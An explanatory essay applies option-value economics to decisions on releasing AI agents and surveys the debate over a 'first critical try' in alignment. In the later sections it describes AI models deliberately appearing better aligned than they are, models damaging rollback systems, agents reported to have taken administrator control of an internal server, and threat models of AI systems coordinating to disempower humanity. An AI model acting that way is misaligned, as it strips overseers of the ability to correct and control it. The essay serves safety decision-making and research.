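Since tests and safeguards leave some risk, somebody has to decide when the harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit. Economists studied a similar choice in the 1970s. A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the valley after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this irreversibility adds to the value of leaving the valley alone if people may later learn what it is worth. Claude Henry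 reached a similar result the same year. The added value is called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an agent. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, and releasing it brings a gain of 10 if it is sound and a loss of 200 if it is not. Waiting brings a loss of 2 but lets the developer catch and withhold 80 per cent of unsound models.

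- Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5.
- Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 200 − 2 = 5.5.

Never releasing the model is worth 0, which is more than releasing it at once is worth, so a developer that could learn nothing more should abandon it. If the developer can test the model first, the model is worth more than 0. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. In this example, the test prevents an expected loss of 8 and costs 2, so waiting is worth 6 more than releasing at once.

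If the developer and its customers can repair most of the damage, the loss falls from 200 to 20. Releasing now is then worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 0.2 − 2 = 7.3. Releasing now is better, although the model is as likely to be unsound as before. The two choices are worth the same when the loss is 50. The argument from rollback is right on this point, provided that the repair covers what the model did.

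A developer may also make the wrong decision because other people bear most of the loss. If the full loss is 200 but the developer bears only a tenth of it, the developer counts a loss of 20 and immediate release looks better, even though waiting would be better for everyone taken together.

Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something from it. If the fault is so rare that the test catches only 1 per cent of unsound models, waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9 − 2 = −2.4. That is worse than releasing now, and both are worse than not releasing the model.

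An AI developer can release a model to a tenth of its customers while the rest wait. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that a similar option, developing part of an area instead of all or none of it, changes some conclusions about option value. In the example, the first tenth is worth −0.05. If real use raises the share of unsound models caught from 80 to 95 per cent, the other nine-tenths are worth 0.9 × (9.5 − 0.5 − 2) = 6.3. The total is then 6.25, compared with 5.5 for holding the model back from all customers. If real use reveals nothing beyond what the test would have found, the total is 4.9.

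A small release can therefore be worth the losses it causes, because it can reveal problems that don't show up while effects are held back. The calculation assumes that releasing to a tenth of the customers causes a tenth of the loss. That is reasonable for wrong payments, but not for a leaked secret or a program that spreads by itself.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that costs as well as benefits can be irreversible. A hospital that waits a year for a model that spots dangerous drug combinations may lose patients the model would have saved. Such losses are part of the cost of waiting. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once that cost passes 7.5.

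### The dispute over a first critical try

A developer that loses 200 can still learn from the loss, but some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could cause a loss that leaves nobody to learn from it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time people run a system intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

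Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but argues that it may not carry over to stronger ones. Developers can train and test only under conditions where they would survive a failure, so any good behaviour they produce has to extend to conditions they could not try. Some problems may not appear until those conditions arise. For example, a model needs a certain level of ability to deliberately look better aligned than it is. Researchers could try to produce such problems earlier in a laboratory, but they would first have to foresee them.

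He restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He writes of safe tests, "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe." Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. The 3/*n* bound would not apply to the larger loan, however many ten-dollar loans the person had repaid.

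One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built so that engineers could correct its software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. A developer's rollback system has the same weakness if a model can damage it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's internal servers, though they did not damage a rollback system.

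Yudkowsky also describes the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during the eleven-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the physics well, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

Paul Christiano, who defined the low-stakes setting, replied to the 2022 essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that there will be a first critical try, and thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will irreversibly disempower humanity. But he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand, and sees no reason they could not study deceptive behaviour in weaker models. He also rejects the idea of a single leap, because developers can keep training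 a model as its intelligence gradually increases. He worries more that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to learn the lessons in time.

Gradual training makes each step safer but may not make the whole series safe. If a developer widens a model's abilities in 20 steps, and each step has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of bringing a change that earlier tests missed, the chance of at least one such change is about 18 per cent. Most of these changes could be corrected, but Yudkowsky worries about one that arrives at the step where correction is no longer possible, and perhaps nobody will know in advance which step that is.

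Other defenders of gradual trust rely on correcting mistakes as they appear. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes building and testing safeguards that let a developer change course after building or even deploying a misaligned model. Miclchen suggests holding back nearly all of a new agent's actions at first, releasing more kinds as confidence grows, and tightening the rules again if something goes wrong. This suits actions such as payments, where the firm can raise the limit from €20 to €200 and watch what happens. It offers less protection when the next permission, such as access to the only backup, makes a new kind of harm possible.

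Some replies to *Irretrievability* argue that Yudkowsky and his critics are answering different questions. He asks whether early experiments will teach people enough, while his critics often defend the claim that experiments will teach them something. One commenter says the disagreement comes down to how much of the learning will carry over, and finds nothing in the post that would settle this. Another compares how fast a system goes off course with how fast someone can correct it, which is close to the condition that people must discover a problem and respond to it within the recovery window.

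The space probes show that careful people can fail in new conditions, but they can't provide that missing number. A review in Lawfare also calls the book's central thesis unproven. It says the open questions include how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. One happens only if some AI system could choose to disempower everyone and succeed. He thinks people should work to ensure that no single system ever gains that ability, for example by improving defences and keeping power widely spread. Safety would then depend on what each system can do, and people could survive misjudging its aims.

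Carlsmith thinks it is harder to rule out a group of systems that could succeed together, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others. The risk is lower if the systems cannot coordinate, and lower still if their separate attempts come months apart, because people would have time to notice and correct the first before the second began.
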